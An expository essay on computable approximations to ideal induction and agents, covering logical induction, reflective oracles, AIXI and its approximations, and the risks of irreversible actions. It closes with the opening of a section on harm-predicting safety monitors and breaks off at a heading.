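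Besides improving accuracy, coherence protects a reasoner from sets of bets that guarantee a loss. Someone with the original credences would pay 80 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains, and 40 cents for one that returns a dollar if it doesn't. She would pay $1.20 and get back exactly $1, so she is certain to lose 20 cents. With credences of 0.75 and 0.35, she would lose 10 cents, and with 0.7 and 0.3 she would lose nothing. Glauber De Bona and Staffel showed that a reasoner can approach coherence in a way that improves accuracy and reduces certain losses at the same time.

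Whether a change improves a reasoner's predictions depends on how we measure accuracy. When the probabilities for the next bit sum to less than 1, Solomonoff divides them by their sum. This raises both probabilities, so it lowers the log loss whichever bit comes next. But if the probabilities are 0.6 for a 0 and 0.3 for a 1, dividing by 0.9 raises the squared error from 0.85 to about 0.89 if the next bit is a 1.

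These results support becoming more coherent in the right way, but not moving toward a particular prior. The rain example works because the truth is certain to lie on the line of coherent credences. The universal prior's prediction is a single point, and an approximation's prediction may lie between that point and the truth. If the true probability of a 1 is 0.9, the ideal currently assigns it 0.6, and an approximation assigns it 0.8, moving the approximation closer to the ideal makes it worse. Moving closer would improve predictions on average over environments drawn from the prior, but that is a reason to do it only if we already accept the prior.

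Even coherence can be hard to check when there are many statements. If someone is certain that every condition in the earlier hundred-coin puzzle holds, their beliefs are coherent only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast test of coherence would therefore also be a fast way to tell which such puzzles have solutions.

### Counting the cost of thinking

The statistician I. J. Good proposed including the time and effort of thinking in the standard itself. His Type I rationality means choosing the action with the highest expected value, ignoring the time and effort it takes to decide. Type II rationality subtracts them. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths and the philosopher Thomas Icard have developed a similar idea called resource rationality. They define the best method as the one with the highest expected value, after subtracting the value of the computing resources it uses,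 among the methods that the reasoner's brain or computer can run.

Suppose a forecaster has seen 100 bits and must predict the next 1,000. Each bit of log loss costs her a dollar, so giving every bit even odds would cost $1,000. Computing costs a dollar per trillion steps. She thinks there is a 5% chance that a program of at most 30 bits generates the sequence, and another 5% chance that a program of 31 to 40 bits does. To test a program, she runs it for 1,000 steps and sees whether it prints the 100 bits.

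| Programs to try | Cost of the search | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 bits | about $2 | $50 |
| 31 to 40 bits | about $2,200 | $50 |

The reasoner should search only the shorter programs. Searching programs up to 40 bits long would approximate the ideal more closely, but it would be a worse decision.

Similarly, whenever the stakes are finite and the forecaster's opinions match the universal prior, there is a program length beyond which the effort of searching further outweighs the expected benefit. The weights of all programs add up to at most 1, so the total weight of the programs with exactly L bits must shrink toward zero as L grows, while the number of strings to try doubles with each extra bit. An advocate of resource rationality can therefore keep the universal prior as a source of opinions while rejecting the advice to approximate it as closely as possible.

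The approach also gives a better answer to how much logic a rational person has to know. *Inquiry under bounds (Part 4)*, a post on a philosophy blog, notes that most theorists have struggled to specify a standard between knowing all of logic and knowing none. It takes a consequentialist approach and uses chess as its example, because the rules settle which moves are best but working them out is intractable. On this kind of view, a player with ten seconds left is not irrational to miss a deep combination, because she would probably lose the game by looking for it. With an hour left, she might have no such excuse. The time and the stakes explain why the standard varies between situations, so the variation seems less arbitrary than Carr's discussion of excuses would suggest.

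The main objection is that finding the best use of limited resources is itself hard. Our forecaster needed to know the chance that a program of 31 to 40 bits would print her data. Whether one does so within 1,000 steps is a definite fact, but in general she can find out only by running the programs, which is the computation she is trying to avoid. She therefore needs probabilities for the results of calculations she hasn't done, which is the problem that logical induction addresses. Working out those probabilities also takes time, and so does deciding how much time to spend on them.

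A designer can stop this regress by paying the cost once. If she spends $10,000 testing different search limits for a system that will make a million predictions, the tests add one cent to the cost of each prediction. But she can test only a few methods. There are 2^8,000,000 possible programs that fill a megabyte, and no general procedure can find the best one in a reasonable time. The best one also depends on the environments the system will face, so she still needs a prior.

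Resource rationality is therefore an ideal that reasoners may be unable to reach, like the one it was meant to replace, but its payoffs and costs are partly observable. The designer can run two methods on the same past data and compare their total log loss and computing bills, without knowing how far either is from the best possible method. To expect the same result in future, she has to assume that the new data will resemble the old.

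## Can the standard be changed so that a computable reasoner can meet it?

A designer who compares methods on old data wants only the best of the methods she has, whereas Solomonoff wanted one that could match every computable rival. A computable reasoner can provably meet some standards of this more modest kind.

### Competing with a finite pool

Suppose the designer mixes 1,000 computable predictors, giving each a weight of 1/1,000. The mixture is computable because every predictor in it is. By the regret bound, the mixture's total log loss on any sequence exceeds the best predictor's by at most log 1,000, or about 10 bits. Over a million predictions, that is at most about 0.00001 bits per prediction.

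A pool of a million predictors would raise the limit to only 20 bits, and a pool of 2¹⁰⁰ would raise it to just 100 bits. But the designer has to run every predictor in the pool, which would be impossible with 2¹⁰⁰ of them.

Putnam's argument still applies, so some computable sequence makes the mixture lose at least 971,000 bits in a million symbols. But no predictor in the pool can do more than 10 bits better than the mixture, so the mixture does badly only when every predictor in the pool does badly too. On this sequence, each of them loses more than 970,000 bits.

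Sterkenburg compares this kind of guarantee to Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that we can't prove induction will succeed, since nature may have no pattern to find, but he hoped to prove that it succeeds if any method does. His candidate was the straight rule, which predicts that the frequency observed so far will continue. If there is a long-run frequency, the rule converges to it. But like Laplace's rule, it never learns the sequence 101010…. A mixture of 1,000 predictors would lose at most 10 bits on that sequence if one of them predicted every bit correctly.

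The philosopher Gerhard Schurz bases his "meta-induction" on theorems of this kind. A meta-inductivist weights the available methods by their past success. The theorems hold whatever nature is like, so they justify this policy without presupposing induction. Schurz then argues that ordinary induction has the best record so far, so a meta-inductivist should use it.

The obvious objection is that someone has to choose the pool of methods. Schurz can reply that we can only use methods we have access to, so losing to a method nobody has thought of is not a failing. This seems right as practical advice, but the second half of his argument is weaker, because past success doesn't always distinguish ordinary induction from its rivals. For example, a mixture that starts with equal weights on "always 0" and "a thousand 0s, then 1s" still weights them equally after a thousand 0s.

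### Uncertainty about mathematics

A finite pool doesn't help with resource rationality's problem, which was that the forecaster needed probabilities for the results of calculations she hadn't done. Ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't allow for such probabilities, because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what she knows.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. The laws of probability require a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. If the claim is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian who is certain of the axioms must be certain of the claim too. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit would more sensibly give the claim a probability of about 10%.

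One natural way to predict the results of slow calculations can give the wrong probabilities forever. It treats the results as a sequence of bits and applies a time-limited version of Solomonoff induction. This method draws random programs that must print a guess for each bit within the time limit. It keeps the programs whose guesses match every bit calculated so far, and uses their guesses for later bits to predict those bits.

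Suppose that calculating the bit f(n) takes 2ⁿ steps, and that no faster method can distinguish these bits from tosses of a coin that gives a 1 with probability 1/3. We build a sequence from them in which bit n is f(n) when n is even. Bit 2k + 1 is a 1 if f(2k + 1) and f(10ᵏ) differ, and a 0 if they match. For example, when k = 3, bit 7 is a 1 if f(7) and f(1,000) differ, and bit 1,000 is f(1,000).

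A forecaster has n² steps to predict bit n. For bit 7 she has 49 steps, too few to calculate f(7), which takes 128. Two tosses of the coin differ with probability 2 × (1/3) × (2/3), so she should assign a probability of 4/9 to a 1. For bit 1,000 she has a million steps, enough to calculate f(7) but not f(1,000), so the right probability for a 1 is 1/3. She still doesn't know bit 7, because it also depends on f(1,000).

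Consider two programs that the method might draw:

- Program A prints a 1 at position 7 with probability 4/9 and, independently, a 1 at position 1,000 with probability 1/3.
- Program B prints a 1 at position 7 with probability 4/9. At position 1,000, it calculates f(7) and prints whichever bit is consistent with its earlier guess.

If B's guess at position 7 was right, its guess at position 1,000 is right too, whereas A has to guess correctly twice. Each time the true bits for such a pair become known, A's weight relative to B's falls, on average, by almost half. Eventually, programs like B hold nearly all the weight. But B prints a 1 at position 1,000 with probability 4/9 if f(7) is 0, and 5/9 if f(7) is 1. The method's probability at the powers of ten therefore switches between 4/9 and 5/9 and never settles on 1/3.

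The method goes wrong because it rewards programs for agreeing with their own earlier guesses, even guesses made in ignorance. This problem doesn't arise in ordinary sequence prediction, because the forecaster sees each bit before predicting the next.

### Prices that no fast trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a reasoner who gives the sentence a probability of 0.3 will buy or sell shares at 30 cents. Their set-up has three parts:

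- A deductive process publishes a growing list of theorems, some each day.
- A market sets a price for every sentence each day.
- A trader sees the prices and decides what to buy and sell. The time she takes to choose her strategy on day n can't exceed some fixed polynomial in n.

A trader exploits the market if her possible losses stay within a fixed limit while her possible gains grow without limit. To value her shares on a given day, we consider every way of labelling sentences true or false that fits the theorems published so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

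For example, suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on day 10, she has risked at most $5. After 1,000 days, she has paid $500 for shares worth $1,000, and her profit will keep growing.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose "φ or ψ" is a theorem, though neither φ nor ψ can be proved. A trader who buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents pays $5. At least one of the sentences is true, so her shares are worth at least $10.

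The market also avoids the error in the example with bit 1,000. If the price of "bit 10ᵏ is a 1" kept switching between 4/9 and 5/9 of a dollar, a trader could profit by selling shares, which are worth 1/3 of a dollar on average. She would have to limit her unsettled bets to bound her possible losses, but her profits would still grow forever. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of such sentences converge to the true frequency if no trader of the permitted kind can pick out cases in which the sentences are true more or less often than usual.

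### Putnam's adversary in the market

A computable market has to handle sentences about its own prices, such as "on day n, the price of this sentence is below 50 cents". This sentence is true if its price is below 50 cents, in which case buyers profit, and false otherwise, in which case sellers profit. A trader who bought below 50 cents and sold otherwise would therefore profit at any price. This is Putnam's argument with the trader as the adversary.

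Garrabrant and colleagues block it by requiring that a trader's orders vary continuously with prices, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale. They then prove that the price of the nth such sentence on day n converges to 50 cents as n grows. The price may be slightly above or below 50 cents, but the difference becomes too small for any permitted trader to exploit.

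A rival that knew the exact prices could predict all these sentences perfectly, while the logical inductor would lose about one bit on each. The logical inductor therefore fails, as Putnam said it must, when judged by log loss against every computable rival. It meets the new standard because that standard counts only the profits of fast traders with limited precision.

### How to build the market

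The construction simulates the traders and then chooses prices that they can't exploit:

1. List strategies that cover every polynomial-time trader.
2. Give each trader a range of fixed budgets, and scale back any trade that could lose more than the budget.
3. Combine all the budgeted traders into one firm, with weights small enough to keep the total finite. If any single trader could exploit the market, the firm could too.
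4. On day n, work out how the firm would respond to each possible set of prices. Search for prices at which its trades that day can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

The firm's total gain is then at most $1 (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …), so neither the firm nor any trader in it can exploit the market.

The search in step 4 always succeeds. Suppose there is only one sentence, and at price p the firm buys 0.7 − p shares, selling if this number is negative. At a price of 70 cents, it doesn't trade. If the firm would buy at any price, we set the price at $1, where a buyer can't gain. With many sentences, the order for one may depend on the prices of the others, but Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist as long as the orders vary continuously with the prices.

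### What a logical inductor learns

The main theorems concern patterns that appear faster than anyone can prove them. Suppose a program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For any particular input we can prove it by running the program, which might take 10ⁿ days for input n. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price on day n of "on input n, the program prints 0, 1 or 2" converges to $1 as n grows, long before the proof for each input is available. The sum of the separate prices for 0, 1 and 2 also approaches $1, even while those prices don't reveal which number the program will print.

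The price of each sentence eventually settles, and the settled prices obey the laws of probability. They also include a version of Solomonoff induction. We add symbols b₁, b₂ and so on, which don't appear in the axioms, to stand for the bits of a data sequence. For any finite string, the settled price of the claim that the data begin with that string is at least a fixed fraction of the probability the universal mixture M gives it. The settled prices therefore have regret below a constant against every computable rival, as the ideal does.

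M doesn't dominate the settled prices in return. An infinite string of bits can label every sentence of arithmetic true or false, consistently with the usual axioms. The settled prices give the set of all such strings positive probability, but M gives it probability zero. Otherwise, a program fed random bits could print one of these strings with positive probability, and no program can.

The settled prices are only limit-computable, like the ideal's own predictions, so a computable algorithm has not outdone the ideal. The prices on any given day are computable, and Putnam's argument therefore applies to anyone who uses them to predict the next bit.

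### Nothing is certain by any given day

The criterion for a logical inductor sets no limit on how long learning takes. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. A market that priced every sentence at zero for its first trillion days could therefore qualify. Their own algorithm is more sensible, but they say its convergence bounds are poor.

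It is also extremely slow, because it finds the prices in step 4 by brute force. If the firm trades in 50 sentences, there are about 10¹⁰⁰ ways to price them in whole cents, and the shrinking limit on gains soon requires finer prices. Stricter time limits on the traders would make the market faster but leave more patterns unlearned. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It is valuable because it proves that one computable reasoner can have all these properties together, which was far from obvious.

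### A predictor that belongs to its own class

Logical induction avoids Putnam's argument by limiting the rivals. Another approach keeps all the computable rivals but gives them and the predictor access to the same unusual device.

An ordinary halting oracle doesn't help, because the best predictor for machines that use one needs a stronger oracle. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles, which avoid this regress. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "after history x, is the probability that machine T prints a 1 greater than p?", where T may toss coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. If T sometimes runs forever without printing a bit, the oracle divides the probability of that happening between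 the outputs 0 and 1, so its answers always describe a proper probability distribution.

Suppose a machine asks the oracle whether its own probability of printing a 1 is above 1/2, then prints a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if it is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be false. But if it answers yes half the time, the machine's probability of printing a 1 is exactly 1/2, which is the case where the oracle may answer at random.

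With such an oracle, a machine can find any other machine's probabilities without running it. It queries the oracle on whether the probability is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Twenty queries narrow the answer to within a millionth. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to construct a mixture that can be calculated with the oracle and dominates every predictor that can use the oracle. The paper addresses a problem in game theory, where players need beliefs that allow for each other's actual strategies. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies the same idea to agents that predict their own behaviour.

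Putnam's adversary can use the oracle too. Before each bit, it queries the oracle on whether the predictor's probability of a 1 is above 1/2, then writes 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Whenever the oracle's answer is definite, the predictor loses at least one bit that a rival predictor with access to the adversary's program would not lose. But the adversary is in the class that the predictor dominates, so the expected number of such losses is at most about the length of the adversary's program in bits. At all other steps, the predictor's probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle's answer is random. The adversary's bit is then random too, so no rival can determine it in advance.

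### Learning part of a pattern

The reflective predictor can also learn some patterns that the ideal misses. One is the earlier example in which every even-numbered bit copies the bit before it. The ideal can fail to learn this when the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern, because it doesn't dominate the hybrid that uses the ideal's own forecasts for the odd bits and predicts every copy with certainty.

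Kusum shows that the corresponding hybrid is in the reflective predictor's class. The predictor and the hybrid make identical forecasts for the odd bits, so all the regret comes from the even bits. If the rule takes 30 bits to describe, the predictor's total loss on the even bits is at most 30 bits plus a constant, even if an adversary chooses the odd bits. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had already shown that the rescaled version of the ideal eventually learns deterministic rules of this kind. Kusum's result also covers rules that give only probabilities, but it doesn't settle whether the rescaled ideal can learn those.

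The result extends to rules that give only a range, such as "after a dry day, the chance of rain is between 0.1 and 0.3". Kusum squares the distance by which each forecast falls outside the range and adds up the results. If a rule takes 100 bits to describe and the environment follows it, the expected total is at most about 35 plus a constant, however the environment behaves within the range.

Kusum uses similar comparisons to prove that the predictor is calibrated on every sequence. Suppose the next bit is a 1 in 80% of the cases where the predictor gives that outcome a probability of about 0.7. A rival that copied the predictor but raised those forecasts to 0.75 would gain an average of about 0.027 bits per forecast, or 270 bits over 10,000 forecasts. Dominance limits the rival's total gain, so a mismatch like this can't last forever. Logical inductors have a weaker guarantee. Their average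 error returns arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, but it may not stay there unless they get feedback soon enough.

### What the oracle costs

No computer can act as a reflective oracle. If one could, the reflective predictor would be computable and would still dominate every computable predictor, which Putnam's argument rules out. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. They are weaker than a halting oracle because their random answers hide which programs halt.

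The three approaches compare as follows.

| | Finite pool | Logical induction | Reflective oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it competes with | The predictors in the pool | Polynomial-time traders whose orders vary continuously with prices | Every predictor that can use the oracle, including all computable ones |
| Whether a computer can run it | Yes, if it can run every member | Yes in principle, but far too slowly | No, though a program can approach it in the limit |
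| What it promises after finitely many steps | Regret of at most 10 bits for 1,000 predictors | Nothing that follows from the criterion alone | Regret of at most the rival's complexity plus an unspecified constant |

The reflective predictor has the strongest guarantee, but only for someone who has the oracle. A forecaster who approximates the oracle and stops according to an explicit rule has an ordinary computable predictor, which will fail on some computable sequence. A logical inductor is computable, but the forecaster may have to wait longer than the age of the universe for a useful probability. If she needs a forecast this week, only the finite pool can provide one. The pool's guarantee holds from the first bit and rests on the same inequality as the ideal's, but it covers only the methods in the pool.

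## What changes when the predictor also chooses actions?

An agent's actions partly determine what it observes next, whereas a weather forecast has no effect on the weather. In 2000, Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff induction to agents with a design called AIXI. It uses a universal mixture to predict what each action would lead to, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is incomputable too, so using it requires an approximation. Small errors can do much more harm to an agent than to a forecaster.

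### How AIXI chooses an action

The agent and its environment take turns. At step t, the agent takes an action a(t) and receives a percept e(t), which consists of an observation and a numerical reward r(t). A hypothesis is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and prints percepts. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give a one-line formula for AIXI's choice at step t when it plans ahead to step h:

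a(t) = arg max_{a(t)} Σ_{e(t)} … max_{a(h)} Σ_{e(h)} [r(t) + … + r(h)] × Σ_q 2^(−length of q)

It is easiest to read from right to left:

- The last sum covers every program q that would print the percepts e(1) to e(h) if given the actions a(1) to a(h). Programs that contradict the history contribute nothing, so the sum is proportional to the universal mixture's probability for that future.
- The square brackets contain the total reward in that future.
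- Each Σ over percepts averages over what the environment might do at that step.
- Each max picks the best action at that step, given everything the agent would have seen by then.
- The arg max at the front returns the first action of the best plan. After the next percept, the agent repeats the whole calculation.

AIXI will give up some immediate reward for useful information, because its later actions can depend on earlier percepts. In one of Veness and colleagues' test games, one door hides a tiger and the other hides gold. The reward is 10 for finding the gold, −100 for finding the tiger, and −1 for listening, which reveals the tiger's side with 85% accuracy. Opening a door without listening has an expected reward of −45. Opening the more promising door has an expected reward of −6.5 after listening once, and about 6.7 after two results that agree. An agent that looks several steps ahead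 will therefore listen before it opens a door.

### Accurate predictions don't guarantee high rewards

The ideal's bound on total squared prediction error still holds whatever actions an agent takes. But Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, shows that no similar bound holds for rewards. In one of his examples, only one action ever earns a reward. If there are about a million possible actions, 20 bits are enough to specify the right one, but any agent might fail about a million times before finding it. Someone predicting a sequence sees the right answer after every wrong guess, whereas this agent learns only that one more action doesn't work. Hutter doesn't count this against AIXI, since no agent without prior knowledge could do better.

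In another of his examples, the agent's first action permanently sets its reward to either 1 or 0 per step. The two possible environments differ in which action leads to the reward of 1. Any agent that starts without knowing which environment it is in does terribly in one of them.

### An action that can't be undone

Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 per step. A second action, which the agent has never tried, permanently fixes the reward at either 1 or 0 per step. The exact Bayesian has a credence of 0.4 that it would be 1.

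The second action has an expected reward of 0.4 per step and the safe action 0.5, so the exact Bayesian always takes the safe one. Both hypotheses predict the safe action's reward of 0.5, so observing it never changes the credence of 0.4. If the second action would have yielded 1, the agent forgoes half the available reward forever, even though it predicts every percept perfectly.

The Bayesian agent avoids the second action only because the choice is permanent. If it could go back to the safe action after a reward of 0, trying the second action once would raise its expected total reward over 1,000 steps from 500 to about 700.

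An agent whose approximation mistakenly assigns a credence of 0.51 instead of 0.4 estimates the second action's expected reward at 0.51 per step, so it takes that action.

| Total reward over 1,000 steps | If the untried action pays 1 | If it pays 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian (credence 0.4) | 500 | 500 |
| Approximation (credence 0.51) | 1,000 | 0 |

The approximation does better than the exact Bayesian in one case and loses everything in the other. The same error would hardly matter in a pure prediction problem, where it adds about 0.035 bits to the expected log loss, and only once, because the first reward from the second action shows which case holds. As long as both agents stick to the safe action, their forecasts are identical, so testing those forecasts can't reveal that one agent is about to take the risky second action.

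The approximation's mistaken choice loses an average of only 0.1 per step, less than the error of 0.11, when judged by the exact credence. An error this small can change the decision only when the two options are close in expected value. Because the exact credence depends on the prior, the small loss is reassuring only to someone who trusts that prior.

### A prior that experience never corrects

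Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that some universal priors make AIXI avoid almost everything. They start with any computable policy π, a rule that picks an action after each history, and any universal mixture ξ. Then they construct a new mixture:

1. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν gives it a reward of 0 forever.
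2. Combine the two, with weight 1/2 on ν and weight ε/2 on ξ, where ε is a small positive number.

The result is also a universal mixture, because it includes ξ. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give every percept the same probability, so no evidence can shift weight from one to the other. If ε is 0.01, ν keeps about 99% of the weight. With rewards between 0 and 1, the expected value of departing from π is below 0.01, so the agent follows π as long as it expects π to earn more than that. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior.

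Suppose the agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right. AIXI with this prior will also get a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing. It avoids this only if it maximizes just the next reward, because then the threat of later punishment has no effect and it predicts well.

Changing the prior in this way would barely affect a forecaster. The new mixture gives ξ a weight of 0.005, so by dominance the mixture's total log loss exceeds ξ's by at most about 7.6 bits on any sequence. The damage to AIXI has no such limit, and Leike and Hutter conclude that no invariance theorem can hold for it.

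A dogmatic prior seems to require a contrived universal machine, so we shouldn't expect a typical universal prior to be this bad. Leike and Hutter agree that such machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One attempt ranked machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the equations had no solution. Another idea is to require short interpreters to and from a reference machine, but then someone has to choose the reference machine. The two-action example is more worrying than the dogmatic prior because it needs only a moderately pessimistic prior and one irreversible choice.

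Laurent Orseau proved by 2013 that in some computable environments AIXI never learns to act optimally. Its estimate of how much reward its own policy will earn converges to the truth, but its estimates for actions it doesn't take may stay wrong forever. Some descriptions of AIXI are therefore too optimistic. Veness and colleagues write that it will learn an accurate model and "proceed to act optimally", and *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) makes the same claim for any environment with positive prior probability.

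A stronger result holds where no mistake is permanent. Suppose the next state depends only on the current state and action, and an agent can always get from any state to any other. Then the performance of a Bayesian agent that plans further and further ahead converges to the best possible.

### How close can a computable agent get to AIXI's score?

In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. By definition, no agent scores higher than AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents AIXI as this upper bound and calls the incomputability of both AIXI and the measure "the big crux".

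Leike and Hutter prove that computable agents can score as close to AIXI as we like. If each reward counts for 1% less than the one before, the rewards after the first 459 steps carry less than 1% of the total weight. An agent that followed a finite table of AIXI's actions for every history of up to 459 steps would therefore score within 0.01 of AIXI, on a scale from 0 to 1, even if it acted foolishly from then on. Nobody could draw up this table, just as nobody could draw up the table of the ideal's predictions.

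A high score also means little unless we can justify the choice of universal machine. Any computable policy, including one that always does nothing, scores close to the maximum under some universal machine. AIXI built for one machine can score close to the minimum under another.

### Forcing the agent to explore

One remedy for a bad prior is to make the agent try things it expects to be bad. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp adds such exploration to a Bayesian agent. At each step, the agent's shortfall is the gap between the reward it will earn and the most that any policy could earn from its current position. In every computable environment, the average shortfall goes to zero, whichever universal machine we use.

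To meet this standard in the two-action example, an agent must eventually try the second action. If the reward is then 0 forever, no policy could earn anything from that point, so the shortfall is zero and the agent counts as optimal. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent can meet the standard by walking into a trap, and that BayesExp has to take actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to lose an extremely large amount of reward. They leave open what a better standard would be.

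### AIXItl

Hutter's computable version of AIXI, called AIXItl, chooses among policies whose programs are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per action. Each program must output both an action and an estimate of the future reward. To stop programs from boasting, AIXItl requires a proof that a program never claims more than its expected reward under the universal mixture:

1. Check every possible proof up to some fixed length, and keep each program that has such a proof and is at most l bits long.
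2. At each step, run all these programs for up to t steps.
3. Take the action proposed by the program with the highest estimate.

The expected reward is incomputable, but a program can approach it from below, so it is possible to prove that a cautious estimate isn't too high. AIXItl's estimate is always at least as high as that of any program that meets the requirements.

Each action takes about 2ˡ × t steps, as in a Levin search, so AIXItl is too slow to be practical unless l is small. The initial search for proofs usually takes far longer. Hutter also notes that some good policies may have no short proof of their merits. AIXItl may also switch programs in the middle of a task, which is like taking over someone else's chess game halfway through. Because it evaluates policies using the universal mixture, it is still vulnerable to a bad prior.

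### An agent that learned to play Pacman

Veness and colleagues built what they describe as the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. They replaced the universal mixture with a version of context tree weighting that also takes the agent's actions into account.

They also replaced the exhaustive planning with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures from the mixture. It samples actions that have done well so far more often, but still tries the others occasionally. In their version of Pacman, each step takes 26 bits to encode, so there could be up to 2¹⁰⁴ (about 2 × 10³¹) futures four steps ahead. The agent sampled 500 before each move.

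With enough experience and search, the agent approached optimal play in eight small games. The table shows what it needed in four of them.

| Game | Steps of experience | Futures sampled per move | Time per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger behind one of two doors | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 seconds |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 seconds |
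| Three-card poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 seconds |

Pacman was much harder. It has about 10⁶⁰ possible states, and the agent could see only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

The researchers made the agent explore by acting at random some of the time, rather than relying on Bayesian reasoning to decide when to explore. It planned only a few steps ahead, which was too short a horizon for most information to appear worth gathering. In Pacman, nearly all its early moves were random, and more than a third still were after 100,000 steps. Random moves are reasonable for learning a game that restarts after each failure, but they would be reckless in the two-action example. The other main limitation was the agent's narrow class of hypotheses. Veness and colleagues thought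 it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound.

More recent designs change how the agent plans. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* describes Self-AIXI, which avoids exhaustive search by predicting its own actions. It keeps a Bayesian mixture of policies, gives more weight to those that predict its behaviour well, and gradually improves its estimates of each action's value. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces AIQI, which works directly with the agent's return instead of a model of the environment. The return is the agent's reward over a fixed number of future steps, rounded down to one of M levels. With M = 10, a return of 0.37 becomes 0.3. Practical versions of AIXI are still an open research problem. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) calls them "a key area of interest" and cites the agent of Veness and colleagues, which was by then more than a decade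 old.

### Steering into rare histories

A network that learns from records of an agent's behaviour is trained mostly on what that agent usually did. If the agent took action B in only one run in a million, training weights errors in the histories after B by one millionth. As in Li and Teng's construction for rare environments, the network's loss could be within 0.01 bits of the exact mixture's overall and still be 10,000 bits higher after B.

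Suppose the network overestimates the reward that follows action B, which the recorded agent takes in one run in a million. If we used the network only to forecast that agent's experience, the error would matter only in those runs. But an agent that plans with the network chooses which histories occur, so it will take B in every run.

Planning also tends to favor actions whose rewards the network overestimates. Suppose the safe action gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and 100 rarely tried actions each give 0.4. The network has an independent 5% chance of overestimating each rarely tried action's reward by 0.2. The chance that at least one of them looks better than the safe action is over 99%. Searching over more actions makes such a mistake more likely unless the network's predictions also improve.

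If the agent can undo its mistake, it loses a little reward and gains useful data. If not, it has to keep acting in the situations where its predictions are least reliable. Training on more runs that include B would help, as it does for other rare cases. But those runs have to come from letting an agent take B or from simulating the results, and a simulation is only useful if its designers already know roughly what B does.

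### Can an agent include itself among its hypotheses?

AIXI considers only environments that a program can simulate or at least approximate from below. No program can carry out AIXI itself, so if the environment contains a second AIXI, the true environment may not be among those the first one considers, and the theorems about its predictions no longer apply.

AIXI also can't represent itself as part of the world. In Hutter's model, the agent and the environment have separate memories, neither can inspect the other's, and they interact only through actions and percepts. A real robot's memory and power supply are part of its environment. Hutter gives the example of a robot that works perfectly until its battery runs out and then stops forever. It can't learn from experience that it should have recharged, so he says such a robot can't start from scratch.

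A computable agent escapes only part of this problem. It is a program, so Solomonoff's full list includes computable environments that contain it, but the agent can't use the full list. If it runs every hypothesis of up to l bits for t steps, each prediction takes about 2ˡ × t steps. With l = 20, an environment that contained a copy of the agent would need about a million times more than t steps. Raising t doesn't help, because the agent slows down by the same factor. Giving the agent its own source code doesn't help either, because it could easily store the code but couldn't run it to completion within t steps.

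An agent can sometimes predict another agent as capable as itself without simulating it. In rock-paper-scissors, the agent built by Veness and colleagues learned that its opponent always repeated rock after winning with it. This works against an opponent with fixed habits, but an opponent that is also trying to predict the agent may change its habits in response.

More computing power can't fully solve the problem of agents predicting each other. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match while the second wins if they differ. If each could predict the other with certainty, the first would always match and the second would always differ, which is impossible. Reflective oracles avoid this contradiction, but no computer can act as one. A computable agent can simulate agents that compute much less than it does, but it has no general guarantee of predicting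 an equal that is trying to predict it.

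## Do safety guarantees for exact Bayesian reasoning carry over to trained networks?

One way to make a powerful agent safer is to have a separate predictor estimate the chance of harm before each action, and block the action if the chance is too high. Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators have proposed such predictors and proved guarantees for them. The guarantees are for an exact Bayesian posterior, the weights a Bayesian gives to hypotheses after seeing the data. Any version people can build will have to use a trained network instead.

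### A bound on the probability of harm

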